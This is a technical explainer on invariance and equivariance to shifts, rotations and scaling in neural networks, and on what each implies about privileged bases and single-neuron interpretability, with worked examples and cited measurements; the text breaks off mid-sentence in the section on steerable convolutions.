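# Shift, rotation and scaling invariance in neural networks, and what each says about a privileged basis

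## The three transformations and what a privileged basis is

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. The list of numbers that one layer produces for an input is that layer's activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 axes, one per neuron (or one per channel, in many image networks). A result is invariant to shift, rotation or scaling if it stays the same under that change. The change may be to the input or to the coordinates in which a layer stores its numbers. Researchers use the same words for both kinds of change, but only some of these invariances bear on whether a single neuron means something.

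Coordinates depend on a choice of axes. A change of basis replaces the axes, so every point stays where it is but its coordinates change. In a network, this takes two matrix multiplications, one to make the change and one to cancel it. Suppose a layer produces (3, 1) and the next layer has the weights (1, −1), so that it computes 3 − 1 = 2. If we rotate both vectors by the same quarter turn, the activations become (−1, 3) and the weights become (1, 1). The first neuron now holds −1 instead of 3, but the next layer still computes −1 + 3 = 2. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that where only linear operations surround a layer, one can apply any invertible matrix M before it and M⁻¹ after it without changing the final output.

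### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant to a transformation T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is a matching transformation of the output that depends on T but not on x. For example, a function that counts the red pixels in a picture of a red ball is invariant to moving the ball within the frame. A function that returns the ball's position is equivariant, because moving the ball ten pixels to the right changes the output by (10, 0). *CyCNN* (2020), a paper on an image classifier designed to handle rotation, describes invariance as the case of equivariance in which T′ leaves the output unchanged. Every invariant function is therefore equivariant, but the reverse does not hold.

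*Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) attributes to confusion between invariance and equivariance the common belief that convolutional networks recognise objects regardless of position simply because of how they are built. A convolution slides one small filter across the image, and when the image shifts, the filter's output shifts with it, so the operation is equivariant rather than invariant.

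### Shift, rotation and scaling as formulas

For an activation vector x, the three transformations are:

- shift: x ↦ x + b, with the same vector b for every input;
- rotation: x ↦ Rx, where R is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that RᵀR is the identity (this takes in reflections as well as turns);
- isotropic scaling: x ↦ ax, with one positive number a for all coordinates.

A shift preserves the distances between activation vectors but changes the angles between them, measured from the origin. A rotation preserves both, and isotropic scaling preserves angles but multiplies every distance by the same factor, a. Per-neuron scaling multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. It generally preserves neither distances nor angles, and describing it requires specifying the axes.

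The formulas for an image look similar to those for an activation vector, but they act on positions rather than on the numbers themselves. Let I(u) be the brightness at position u. Moving the content by t gives I(u − t), rotating it by R gives I(R⁻¹u), and enlarging it by a factor s gives I(u/s). For example, moving the content of the three-pixel row (5, 0, 0) one place to the right gives (0, 5, 0). Adding the constant vector (1, 1, 1) to the original row gives (6, 1, 1), which is the same picture made brighter. Both operations are called "shift" or "translation".

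Each transformation can act on four different things:

| What changes | Shift | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Moving a cat across a photograph, or a phrase to a later place in a text | Turning the photograph | Making the cat larger |
| The activation vector | Adding one vector b to every activation vector of a layer | Multiplying them all by one orthogonal matrix | Multiplying them all by one positive number |
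| The parameters | Adding a constant to a set of weights or biases | Writing the weights in rotated coordinates | Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's |
| A representation under comparison | Adding b to one network's vectors before comparing them with another's | Rotating one network's vectors first | Rescaling one network's vectors first |

The rows are related. Rotating an activation vector without changing the output requires rotating the weights on either side of it, as in the quarter turn above. The parameters still need their own row because training acts on them directly. Some optimisers, the rules that update the weights during training, handle each weight separately, so the course of training can depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

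In the last row, a researcher has recorded a table of activations from each of two networks and wants to score how alike the tables are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write such a table as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. They call a similarity measure invariant to a group of transformations if applying them to either table leaves the score unchanged. Here, whoever designs the measure chooses its invariances by deciding which differences to ignore.

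### The senses of "translation invariance"

In work on images, the term means that moving the content does not change the network's output. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) formally defines it as invariance to every member of a group of translations of the input. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) uses the term in the same sense when discussing whether a network can identify an image anywhere on the canvas. The counterpart for text is that only the distance between two words matters, so two words three places apart have the same relation at the start of a document as on its tenth page. In both cases, content moves from one position to another.

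Klabunde and colleagues use "translation" in its ordinary geometric sense, to mean adding the same vector to every row of a table of activations. This is unrelated to moving an object within a picture, and a network could be invariant to either change without being invariant to the other.

A looser use of "translation invariance" also covers insensitivity to rotation and resizing, but there is no clear example to cite. The closest is a master's thesis, *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), which says pooling (the step that summarises neighbouring values) makes convolution "slightly invariant to translation, rotation and shifting", although translation and shifting are the same thing. *CyCNN* uses "spatial invariance" as an umbrella term for invariance to small movements, turns and changes of size. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* lists scale, translation and rotation invariance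 separately, which is safer because a network can have one without the others.

### Privileged basis: a structural claim and a measured one

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that some part of the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. The usual cause is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, its effect depends on where the axes are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. Only linear operations act directly on these vectors, so we can multiply them by an invertible matrix M, and compensate with M⁻¹ in the weights that follow, without changing the model's output. There is therefore no reason to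 expect one axis to differ from any other direction.

That is a claim about structure, and one can usually settle it by reading the architecture and the training procedure. People often use the same term for a second claim, that the network's features (the properties of the input that it represents) in fact lie along the axes. This second claim, called basis alignment, neither implies the first nor follows from it, and only measurement can establish it.

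*Toy Models* describes a privileged basis as an incentive for features to line up with the axes, but notes that often they do not. One reason is superposition, the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. A thousand features cannot each have their own neuron in a layer of five hundred. *Softmax Linear Units* reports that in blinded trials on trained transformer language models, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for about 35% of the neurons in the MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each token's vector. The share rose to 60% with an activation function designed to favour features that sit on a single axis. Both versions of the layer have a privileged basis, so that alone cannot explain the difference. The increase is also not an exact measure of the gain in alignment, because the improvement was smaller in the largest model and there was some evidence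 that the new function had just made other features harder to find by shrinking their values.

A feature can lie on an axis even when no operation treats that axis specially. If a layer has only linear operations around it, we can pick any feature direction and choose M to map it onto the first axis. Applying M⁻¹ downstream then leaves the network's output unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues mention a similar case in word embeddings, where an axis may run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark".

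Alignment can also appear where the architecture gives no reason to expect it. The residual stream of a transformer is the running activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) argued that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate it along with all the matrices that touch it and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined its outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with values many times larger than the rest, and provisionally attributed them to the optimiser. If this is right, the alignment has a structural cause in the training rather than the architecture.

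They measure kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value means that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, which they take as the sign of a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, though, because features aligned with the axes would also produce it if their values were Gaussian.

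### Why it matters for reading single neurons

One way to interpret a network is to find out which inputs activate each neuron. This has had some successes. For example, *Softmax Linear Units* cites work that gave seven separate lines of evidence that a handful of neurons in an image network respond to curves. But the method assumes that individual neurons are meaningful units of the network, which is not true in a layer without a privileged basis.

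*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest demonstration. Two features lie on the axes of a plane, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the features to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic. The rotation can be reversed, so no information is lost, and the two directions are still at right angles. If every operation around the layer is linear, the two versions are in practice the same network, and a researcher who reported single-feature neurons in the first and polysemantic neurons in the second would be describing a difference in the choice of coordinates.

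Shi and colleagues compare this case with an example of superposition, in which five feature directions lie in the same plane. Some of those directions must overlap, and no rotation can give each of the five its own axis. A polysemantic neuron is therefore poor evidence of superposition unless we know something about the basis.

Elhage and colleagues conclude in *Toy Models* that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis, and they generally use the word "neuron" only in that case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, similarly says that features in a privileged basis "can but need not align with neurons". A privileged basis therefore makes it reasonable to try interpreting single neurons, but doesn't guarantee success. Without one, researchers have to find meaningful directions by other means. In a word embedding,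 for instance, they can subtract the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" to get a direction for gender.

### Passing a change of basis through an operation

To settle the structural question for any single operation σ, we can check which changes of basis can be made before it and undone after it. A change of basis T qualifies if there is an invertible matrix T′ such that σ(Tx) = T′σ(x) for every x. The next layer's weights can then absorb the inverse of T′, leaving the network's output unchanged. This is the same definition of equivariance that the image papers use, but they apply it to a whole network and its input, while here it applies to one step inside the network and its coordinates.

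In the simplest case, T′ = T, and the operation and the change commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. ReLU maps the vector x = (1, −1) to (1, 0).

| Change | Change first, then ReLU | ReLU first, then change | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the axes | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Double x | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | Yes |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | No |
| Add (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | No |

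A single vector is enough to refute the claim that a change commutes with ReLU, though not to prove it. The proof for the first two rows is short. ReLU applies the same rule to each coordinate, so it makes no difference which coordinate comes first, and doubling a number never changes its sign. (These two do not exhaust the changes that ReLU allows.)

No choice of T′ can undo the effect of the rotation, because the rotation changes what information ReLU discards. Without the rotation, ReLU maps x = (1, −1) to (1, 0) and y = (0, −2) to (0, 0), so a later layer can tell them apart. The 45-degree rotation takes x to (1.41, 0) and y to (1.41, −1.41). ReLU then gives (1.41, 0) for both, so no later layer can distinguish them.

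Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran the experiment on a small convolutional network trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated this for each subsequent layer in turn. Accuracy fell badly, to about the level of a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights. In a purely linear network, the later layers could have cancelled each rotation exactly. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, more so for deeper layers.

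This result depends on the freezing. If the rotated layer had been free to train, its weights could have absorbed the rotation before the nonlinearity. The experiment shows that we can't rotate features already learned for one set of axes and expect the rest of the network to adjust. It doesn't show that only one arrangement of features works well. When Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting points, the neurons did not match up well even after the best reordering, and making the networks wider hardly helped. ReLU fixes the axes, but the features learned along them can still vary a good deal between training runs.

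The last row of the table fails for a different reason. Adding (1, 1) moves the zero point, where ReLU has its threshold, but doesn't change the direction of any axis. A failed shift is evidence of a special origin, but only a failed rotation is evidence of special axes, because an operation can depend on the origin without depending on the axes. For example, dividing a vector by its own length commutes with every rotation but not with shifts. Adding (1, 0) to (3, 4) and then dividing gives (0.71, 0.71), while dividing first and then adding gives (1.6, 0.8).

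## Shifting an image through a convolutional network

The commutation test also works on a convolution, except that the change now acts on positions in an image rather than on a layer's neurons. Take a one-dimensional image with a single channel and brightness values x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. A filter with weights a₀, a₁, … produces the output

yⱼ = Σₖ aₖ xⱼ₋ₖ.

Moving the content t places to the right replaces xⱼ with xⱼ₋ₜ. The output at position j becomes Σₖ aₖ xⱼ₋ₜ₋ₖ, which is yⱼ₋ₜ, the old output moved t places. The proof relies on the weight aₖ depending only on the distance k and not on the position j. With several channels, each aₖ becomes a matrix that combines the channels, and the argument is the same. ReLU applies the same function at every position, so it also commutes with the shift, and a stack of such layers is equivariant.

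For example, suppose the filter subtracts from each value the value to its left. It turns (0, 5, 0, 0) into (0, 5, −5, 0), and ReLU turns that into (0, 5, 0, 0). Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0, 0, 5, 0), changes the result to (0, 0, 5, 0), so the output shifts one place too. Global average pooling then replaces each channel with its average over all positions, which is 1.25 in both cases. Moving values to different positions doesn't change their average, so an equivariant network that ends in global pooling is invariant, provided that no values move past the edge.

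Many classifiers end differently. VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, flattens its final map into a vector and passes it to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, identify these layers as the main source of the network's sensitivity to position.

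### Stride, pooling and aliasing

Global pooling guarantees invariance only if everything before it is equivariant, and most convolutional networks contain steps that are not. These networks shrink the map either by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, or by a stride, which moves the filter several pixels at a time. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example of max-pooling over windows of two values. The shifted signal below is the original moved one place to the right, with the last value wrapped round to the front.

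| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Max-pooled in pairs | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average after pooling | 0.5 | 1 |

The pooled signals differ in content as well as position, and so do their averages. Global pooling at the end can't repair this.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum of every overlapping pair, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the original signal. This operation is equivariant because it slides along one position at a time. The second keeps every second value, so after a shift by one, it keeps exactly the values it discarded before.

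Some of this failure is harmless. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same pooling to a steadily rising signal, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gets 1, 3, 5, … before the shift and 2, 4, 6, … after it. No whole-step shift turns one result into the other, but the new values lie halfway between the old ones, as they should when the output has half as many positions. Zhang's signal, by contrast, varies too fast for the coarser grid. Keeping every second value of 0, 1, 0, 1 gives all zeros or all ones, depending on where we start. This is aliasing, in which rapid variation shows up as slow variation that the original signal doesn't contain.

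Equivariance survives for some shifts. With one halving, a two-pixel shift in the input becomes a one-pixel shift in the output, and each further halving doubles the input shift needed to move the output by one pixel. Zhang measured this in a VGG network with five halvings, on 32-pixel-wide pictures. Every layer before the first subsampling was exactly equivariant. After five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to preserve equivariance, which on these pictures means no shift at all.

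A standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding values. Zhang placed the blur between max-pooling's two steps, taking the maximum at every position and discarding some of the results. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the example gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 four times for the shifted one. The sequences still differ, but both now average 0.75. The averages match for any signal that wraps round, because the blurred samples together give every position equal weight. A full network has more nonlinear layers before the final average, so the match is only approximate.

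Zhang measured how often a network assigned the same class to two shifted versions of a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three increasingly strong blurs raised this figure for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, despite a common worry that it would discard useful detail.

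### Image borders

When a camera moves, some content leaves the frame and new content enters, instead of wrapping round to the opposite edge. Zhang used circular shifts for the small pictures so that any loss of equivariance had to come from the network. For ImageNet, Zhang used crops from a larger picture because that is closer to normal use.

The filter also needs values beyond the edge of the picture, and most networks supply zeros. A filter that adds each value to its two neighbours, for example, turns a uniform row (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 3, 3, 2), so the output differs at the edges even though the picture has no features. Later layers can use this difference to work out where something is. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, handles the border by filling the missing pixels with a constant and checking equivariance only in the region where the shifted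 picture is still valid.

### Whole pixels and fractions of a pixel

The proof at the start of this section covers only shifts by a whole number of pixels. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, suggest keeping the term "shift equivariance" for these and using "translation equivariance" for movements of any distance. Their example is a sharp edge between dark and light, photographed with four pixels as (0, 0, 1, 1). If the edge moves right by half a pixel, the third pixel is half covered and the photograph becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 1). An edge detector doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 at the edge in the first photograph and zeros everywhere in the second, even though the layer has no stride or pooling.

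McGreivy and Hakim conclude that no discrete system can be exactly equivariant to continuous translation, because sampling loses information about the scene. In *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025) find that exact equivariance is possible if the scene has no detail too fine for the pixel grid. The pixels then determine the scene completely, so one can reconstruct the continuous image, move it by half a pixel and sample it again. With translation defined this way, convolution is equivariant to continuous translations too, since it only strengthens or weakens frequencies that are already present. McGreivy and Hakim's example falls outside the restriction because a perfectly sharp edge contains unlimited fine detail.

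Even with the restriction, ReLU does not commute with shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Its sharp corner at zero creates detail finer than the pixel grid can represent, which causes aliasing. ReLU does commute with whole-pixel shifts.

Whole-pixel and fractional shifts have different remedies. *UNet-AF* (2026) describes adaptive pooling, in which the sampling grid moves with the content of the image. This restores exact equivariance to whole-pixel shifts but doesn't improve it for fractional ones. To handle those, designers enlarge the feature map, apply the nonlinearity, filter out the finest detail and shrink the map again.

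### Normalisation layers

Most image networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range. Such a layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and usually then applies learned factors and offsets. Scanvic and colleagues prove that, for the layer to be equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, these factors and offsets must be the same at every position. For equivariance to continuous translations, the layer must also compute its standard deviation over all the positions in the map, possibly together with channels or other images. Otherwise it multiplies the activations by a scale that varies across the image, and the product of two varying patterns has finer detail than either. The choice of mean does not affect equivariance in either case.

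They tested this on a ResNet-18's activations for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The error is the cosine distance between the layer's output for a shifted input and the shifted output for the original input, so zero means perfect equivariance.

| Layer | Standard deviation over | Learned numbers vary by | Error, whole-pixel shifts | Error, continuous translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Images and positions | Channel | 0.000000009 | 0.0000013 |
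| Instance normalisation | Positions | (none) | 0.00000001 | 0.0000071 |
| Layer normalisation, whole map | Channels and positions | Channel and position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layer normalisation, channels only | Channels | Channel | 0.000000005 | 0.0024 |
| Alias-free layer normalisation | Channels and positions | Channel | 0.000000009 | 0.0000008 |

Batch, instance and alias-free normalisation pass both tests. Layer normalisation over channels, which the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt uses, passes only for whole-pixel shifts, though its error of 0.0024 on the other test is small. The 0.50 for the whole-map version isn't an estimate for a real trained network, because Scanvic and colleagues set the learned parameters to a mixture of fresh and randomly drawn values.

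### Invariance learned from data

Whether these imperfections matter depends on training. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers trained seven convolutional networks on small images at the left of a large black canvas, then tested them on the same images elsewhere on the canvas. Any drop in accuracy therefore had to come from the change of position. All the networks scored at least 95% at the trained position. Without pretraining, AlexNet and VGG-16 fell to chance at other positions, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets.

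Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better. On 26 handwritten letters, VGG-16 averaged 84% accuracy across the canvas with pretraining and about 5% without it, close to the 3.8% expected by chance. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from training.

Biscione and Bowers suspected that the networks had learned invariance from random cropping, which shows a network the same object in different places. To test this, they trained networks on simple datasets with the objects scattered over the whole canvas. They compared the second-to-last layer's activations for the same object at two positions. A score of 1 meant the activations were identical, and 0 meant they differed as much as those for two unrelated objects. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. The trained networks averaged 0.83 on datasets they had never seen, so the invariance carried over to new kinds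 of object.

When each letter appeared only in its own region during training, the network recognised it only there, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas. Further training could also weaken the learned invariance. In one case, networks that had reached at least 95% accuracy on objects scattered across the canvas were trained further with the objects in one place, and their accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%.

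Architectural fixes gave mixed results in the same experiments. Adding global average pooling to an untrained VGG-16 gave about 98% invariance. ResNet-50 already has global average pooling but did poorly, and its accuracy rose and fell across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern. Biscione and Bowers could not fully explain this pattern, but one would expect it if strides had broken equivariance before the pooling. Zhang's blur and a change to the zero padding each helped only slightly at these large distances.

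Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, also found that invariance comes mostly from training. They compared a ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. An untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant. Training made both networks more invariant, and the trained transformer was slightly more invariant than the trained ResNet-18, even though it lacks the ResNet's convolutional structure.

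Their results make it less likely that cropping is the main cause. A ResNet-18 trained without any augmentation (artificial variation of the training images) was only slightly less invariant to shifts than one trained with it, presumably because the photographs already show objects in enough different places. Augmentation had a much larger effect on accuracy. Randomly shifting the training images by up to 30% raised accuracy from 63.5% to 69.1%, and the standard random crops, which also change the size of objects, raised it to 70.1%.

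Architecture still matters when the data has little variety. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) trained several types of network on small pictures with a wide border, so that the content could move without being cut off. Without augmentation, every network, including one with Zhang's blur, lost accuracy on shifted test pictures, but the non-convolutional networks lost significantly more. Random crops of up to four pixels made all of them more robust, even to shifts larger than any in training. With heavier augmentation, the transformer and a network made only of fully connected layers became competitive with the convolutional ones.

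### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests still find some sensitivity to small shifts. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues moved pictures from 160 ImageNet classes by up to 50 pixels in each direction. On average, VGG-16 lost 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with centred pictures. A version that replaced most of the fully connected layers with global average pooling lost 6 points, and one that also pooled at earlier layers lost 5. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, with pooling windows of two, three and four pixels, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size and dropped in between, as the max-pooling example would suggest. VGG-16 is an old design, though, so these figures don't show how much newer networks would lose.

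Vision transformers have similar problems for partly different reasons. Cutting an image into patches 16 pixels wide is a convolution with a stride of 16, so a shift of one pixel changes what every patch contains. Many of these models also add a position code to each patch, tying it to a fixed place in the image. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured how shifts affect three versions of XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutions: the standard model, one with adaptive sampling, and one with their own filters against aliasing. "Same class" is the share of pictures whose predicted class stayed the same after a random circular shift. The worst-case column counts a picture as correct only if the model gets it right at every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction.

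| XCiT-Small version | Accuracy | Same class, whole pixels | Same class, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The standard model changed its answer for about one picture in twelve after a random whole-pixel shift. An adversary who chose the shift could lower its accuracy by 11 points. The alias-free version almost eliminated the problem for both whole-pixel and fractional shifts, but took seven times as long to train. It also outperformed the other models on more realistic shifts, in which content leaves the frame. A plain vision transformer did worst when the frame moved by whole pixels but was surprisingly competitive when it moved by fractions of a pixel.

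Other evidence suggests that a large transformer can be close to equivariant in practice. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a test of DINOv2, a vision transformer that produces general-purpose image features. The researchers shifted each picture with wraparound, extracted the features, shifted them back and used a linear classifier to label each part of the picture. The score for overlap with the correct regions was 0.760, compared with 0.762 without the shift. They infer that the classifier had largely learned to ignore position information in the features. They expect more trouble when the classifier has little training data, so the result doesn't mean that the features contain no position information.

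### What a shift leaves free

A shift moves whole activation vectors from one position to another without changing the numbers inside them, so a network's response to shifts can't show whether single channels mean anything. Suppose an image has three positions and two channels, with the vectors (3, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A circular shift gives (0, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2). If we then rotate each vector by a quarter turn, we get (0, 0), (−1, 3), (−2, 0). Rotating first and then shifting gives the same result.

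The same holds for any change of channel axes, not just a quarter turn. If X is a table with one row per position and one column per channel, a shift S rearranges the rows and a channel mixing M recombines the columns. We can do these in either order, because (SX)M = S(XM). Michaeli and Soudry use the same fact in their design. The channels all move together, so any fixed linear combination of them moves with them. We can therefore change the channel axes and compensate in the filters on either side. The new filters still use the same weights at every position, so the network is still convolutional. Shift equivariance therefore gives no reason to prefer the original channel axes to any others. If a channel axis is special, something else must make it so, such as a ReLU that acts on each channel separately.

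The mixing must be the same at every position. If we rotate only the vector at the first position, shifting and then rotating gives (0, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2), while rotating and then shifting gives (0, 0), (−1, 3), (0, 2). Most rotations of all six numbers together also give different results depending on the order. Shift equivariance therefore singles out the division of the numbers into positions and channels, but it doesn't single out any axes within the channel space.

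It also singles out a set of axes for the positions. A circular convolution on four positions is a 4 × 4 matrix in which each row is the one above moved one place to the right. Such a matrix is called circulant. The blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ has the rows (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 2), all divided by 4. Four patterns pass through it without changing shape:

| Pattern | After the blur | Multiplied by |
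|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

These are waves of increasing frequency. The blur is useful before subsampling because it removes the fastest one completely. Keeping every second value would otherwise turn that wave into a constant 1 or −1.

Every circulant matrix has the same wave axes, called the Fourier basis, because each matrix is a weighted sum of shifts, a₀I + a₁S + a₂S² + a₃S³. Here I leaves the image unchanged and S moves it one place. If S only multiplies a pattern by a number, then every convolution also multiplies it by a number. For filters that are not symmetric, we have to combine the two middle patterns into the complex waves (1, i, −1, −i) and (1, −i, −1, i). S multiplies the first by −i and the second by i.

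In the Fourier basis, a circular convolution never mixes one frequency with another. With zero padding, this holds only approximately, because the matrix is no longer circulant at the edges. ReLU acts on the value at each position, which mixes frequencies and creates new ones. The Fourier basis is a basis for positions, not for neurons. With several channels, a convolution multiplies the vector of channel values at each frequency by a matrix, and shift equivariance allows that matrix to mix the channels in any way.

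## Rotating and resizing an image

A convolution commutes with shifts because it uses the same weights at every position. Rotating a picture turns its patterns as well as moving them, but the filter keeps its original orientation. For example, a filter might subtract the brightness to the left of each pixel from the brightness to its right. If the left half of a picture is dark and the right half is bright, this filter responds along the edge between them. After a quarter turn the edge is horizontal, so every pixel's left and right neighbours are equal and the filter outputs zeros. A rotation-equivariant filter would output a horizontal line of responses.

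Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive what happens instead. If Lᵣ rotates an image or a filter by r, f is the image, ψ is the filter and ⋆ is convolution, then

(Lᵣf) ⋆ ψ = Lᵣ(f ⋆ Lᵣ⁻¹ψ).

Applying a filter to a rotated picture is the same as rotating the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original picture and rotating the output. A single filter is therefore equivariant if it looks the same after every rotation, but such a filter responds the same way to an edge whichever way it runs. A better solution is a layer that contains every rotated copy of a filter. The layer's outputs taken together are equivariant, even though no single map is.

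### Four orientation channels

Cohen and Welling's group convolution builds the turned copies into the layer. A group is a set of transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. Their simplest example consists of all whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. The first layer computes

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where g is a position together with one of four orientations, and the sum runs over the pixels y and any colour channels. In an ordinary convolution, g would be a position only. Each learned filter now produces four maps, called orientation channels here, which all use the same weights.

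Suppose an image is brighter to the right of a pixel than to its left by 3, and brighter above it than below by 1. Four copies of the difference filter, pointing right, up, left and down, give (3, 1, −3, −1) at that pixel. If we rotate the image a quarter turn anticlockwise about the pixel, the brightness that increased to the right now increases upwards.

| | Original picture | After a quarter turn |
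|---|---|---|
| Four responses | (3, 1, −3, −1) | (−1, 3, 1, −3) |
| After ReLU | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) |

In both rows, each number moves one place along, and the last moves to the front. The same happens at every other pixel, and the pixels also move to their new positions. Turning the image therefore turns each map and cycles the four channels.

In general, after we transform the picture by u, the filter copy at g receives the input that the copy at u⁻¹g received before, so the new output at g is the old output at u⁻¹g. The transformation only moves numbers to new places, so a pointwise function such as ReLU commutes with it.

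The later layers receive four orientation channels for each feature, so their filters need weights for all four. Rotating such a filter means rotating its spatial pattern and cycling its orientation channels. This lets one learned filter detect a particular arrangement of edges in all four orientations. The four channels must also share one bias and, in batch normalisation, one scale factor and one offset.

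Taking the largest of the four values at each position removes the dependence on orientation, but the network's error depends on which layers do this. Cohen and Welling tested networks of similar size on a standard set of randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network had an error of 5.03%, and the best earlier method 3.98%. Group convolutions reduced the error to 3.21% when every layer took the maximum over orientations, and to 2.28% when only the last layer did. Taking the maximum early discards the relative orientation of the parts, so later layers can't detect whether two strokes meet at the correct angle.

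Group convolutions also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects usually appear upright. Building quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network cut its error from 9.45% to 6.46%, or from 5.61% to 4.94% when the training pictures included flips and small shifts. This may be because small features such as edges occur in many orientations even when whole objects do not.

### Features that rotate with the image

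With group convolutions, sixteen orientations require sixteen channels per filter. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Steerable CNNs*, give a more general theory in which the cost need not grow with the number of orientations. They require only that when the image rotates by g, the channel values at each position change by a matrix ρ(g) that doesn't depend on the image:

f(x) ↦ ρ(g) f(g⁻¹x).

In the group convolution above, ρ(g) is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the channels. Group convolutions are therefore one kind of steerable network. The other main choice for ρ(g) is a rotation matrix, which makes each feature an arrow that turns with the picture.

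In the example, we can keep just the horizontal and vertical differences, (3, 1). A quarter turn of the picture changes them to (−1, 3), and an eighth of a turn changes them to (1.41, 2.83). Two channels are enough for every angle. To keep this property from layer to layer, the filter weights k must satisfy k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹, where ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe how a rotation g changes the layer's input and output features. Before training, the designer works out a set of filter patterns that satisfy this equation, and the network then learns how much of each to use.

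For linear operations, orientation channels and rotating arrows are two ways of writing the same thing. Four orientation responses (a, b, c, d) can be rewritten as their sum, an alternating sum a − b + c − d, and a pair (a − c, b − d):

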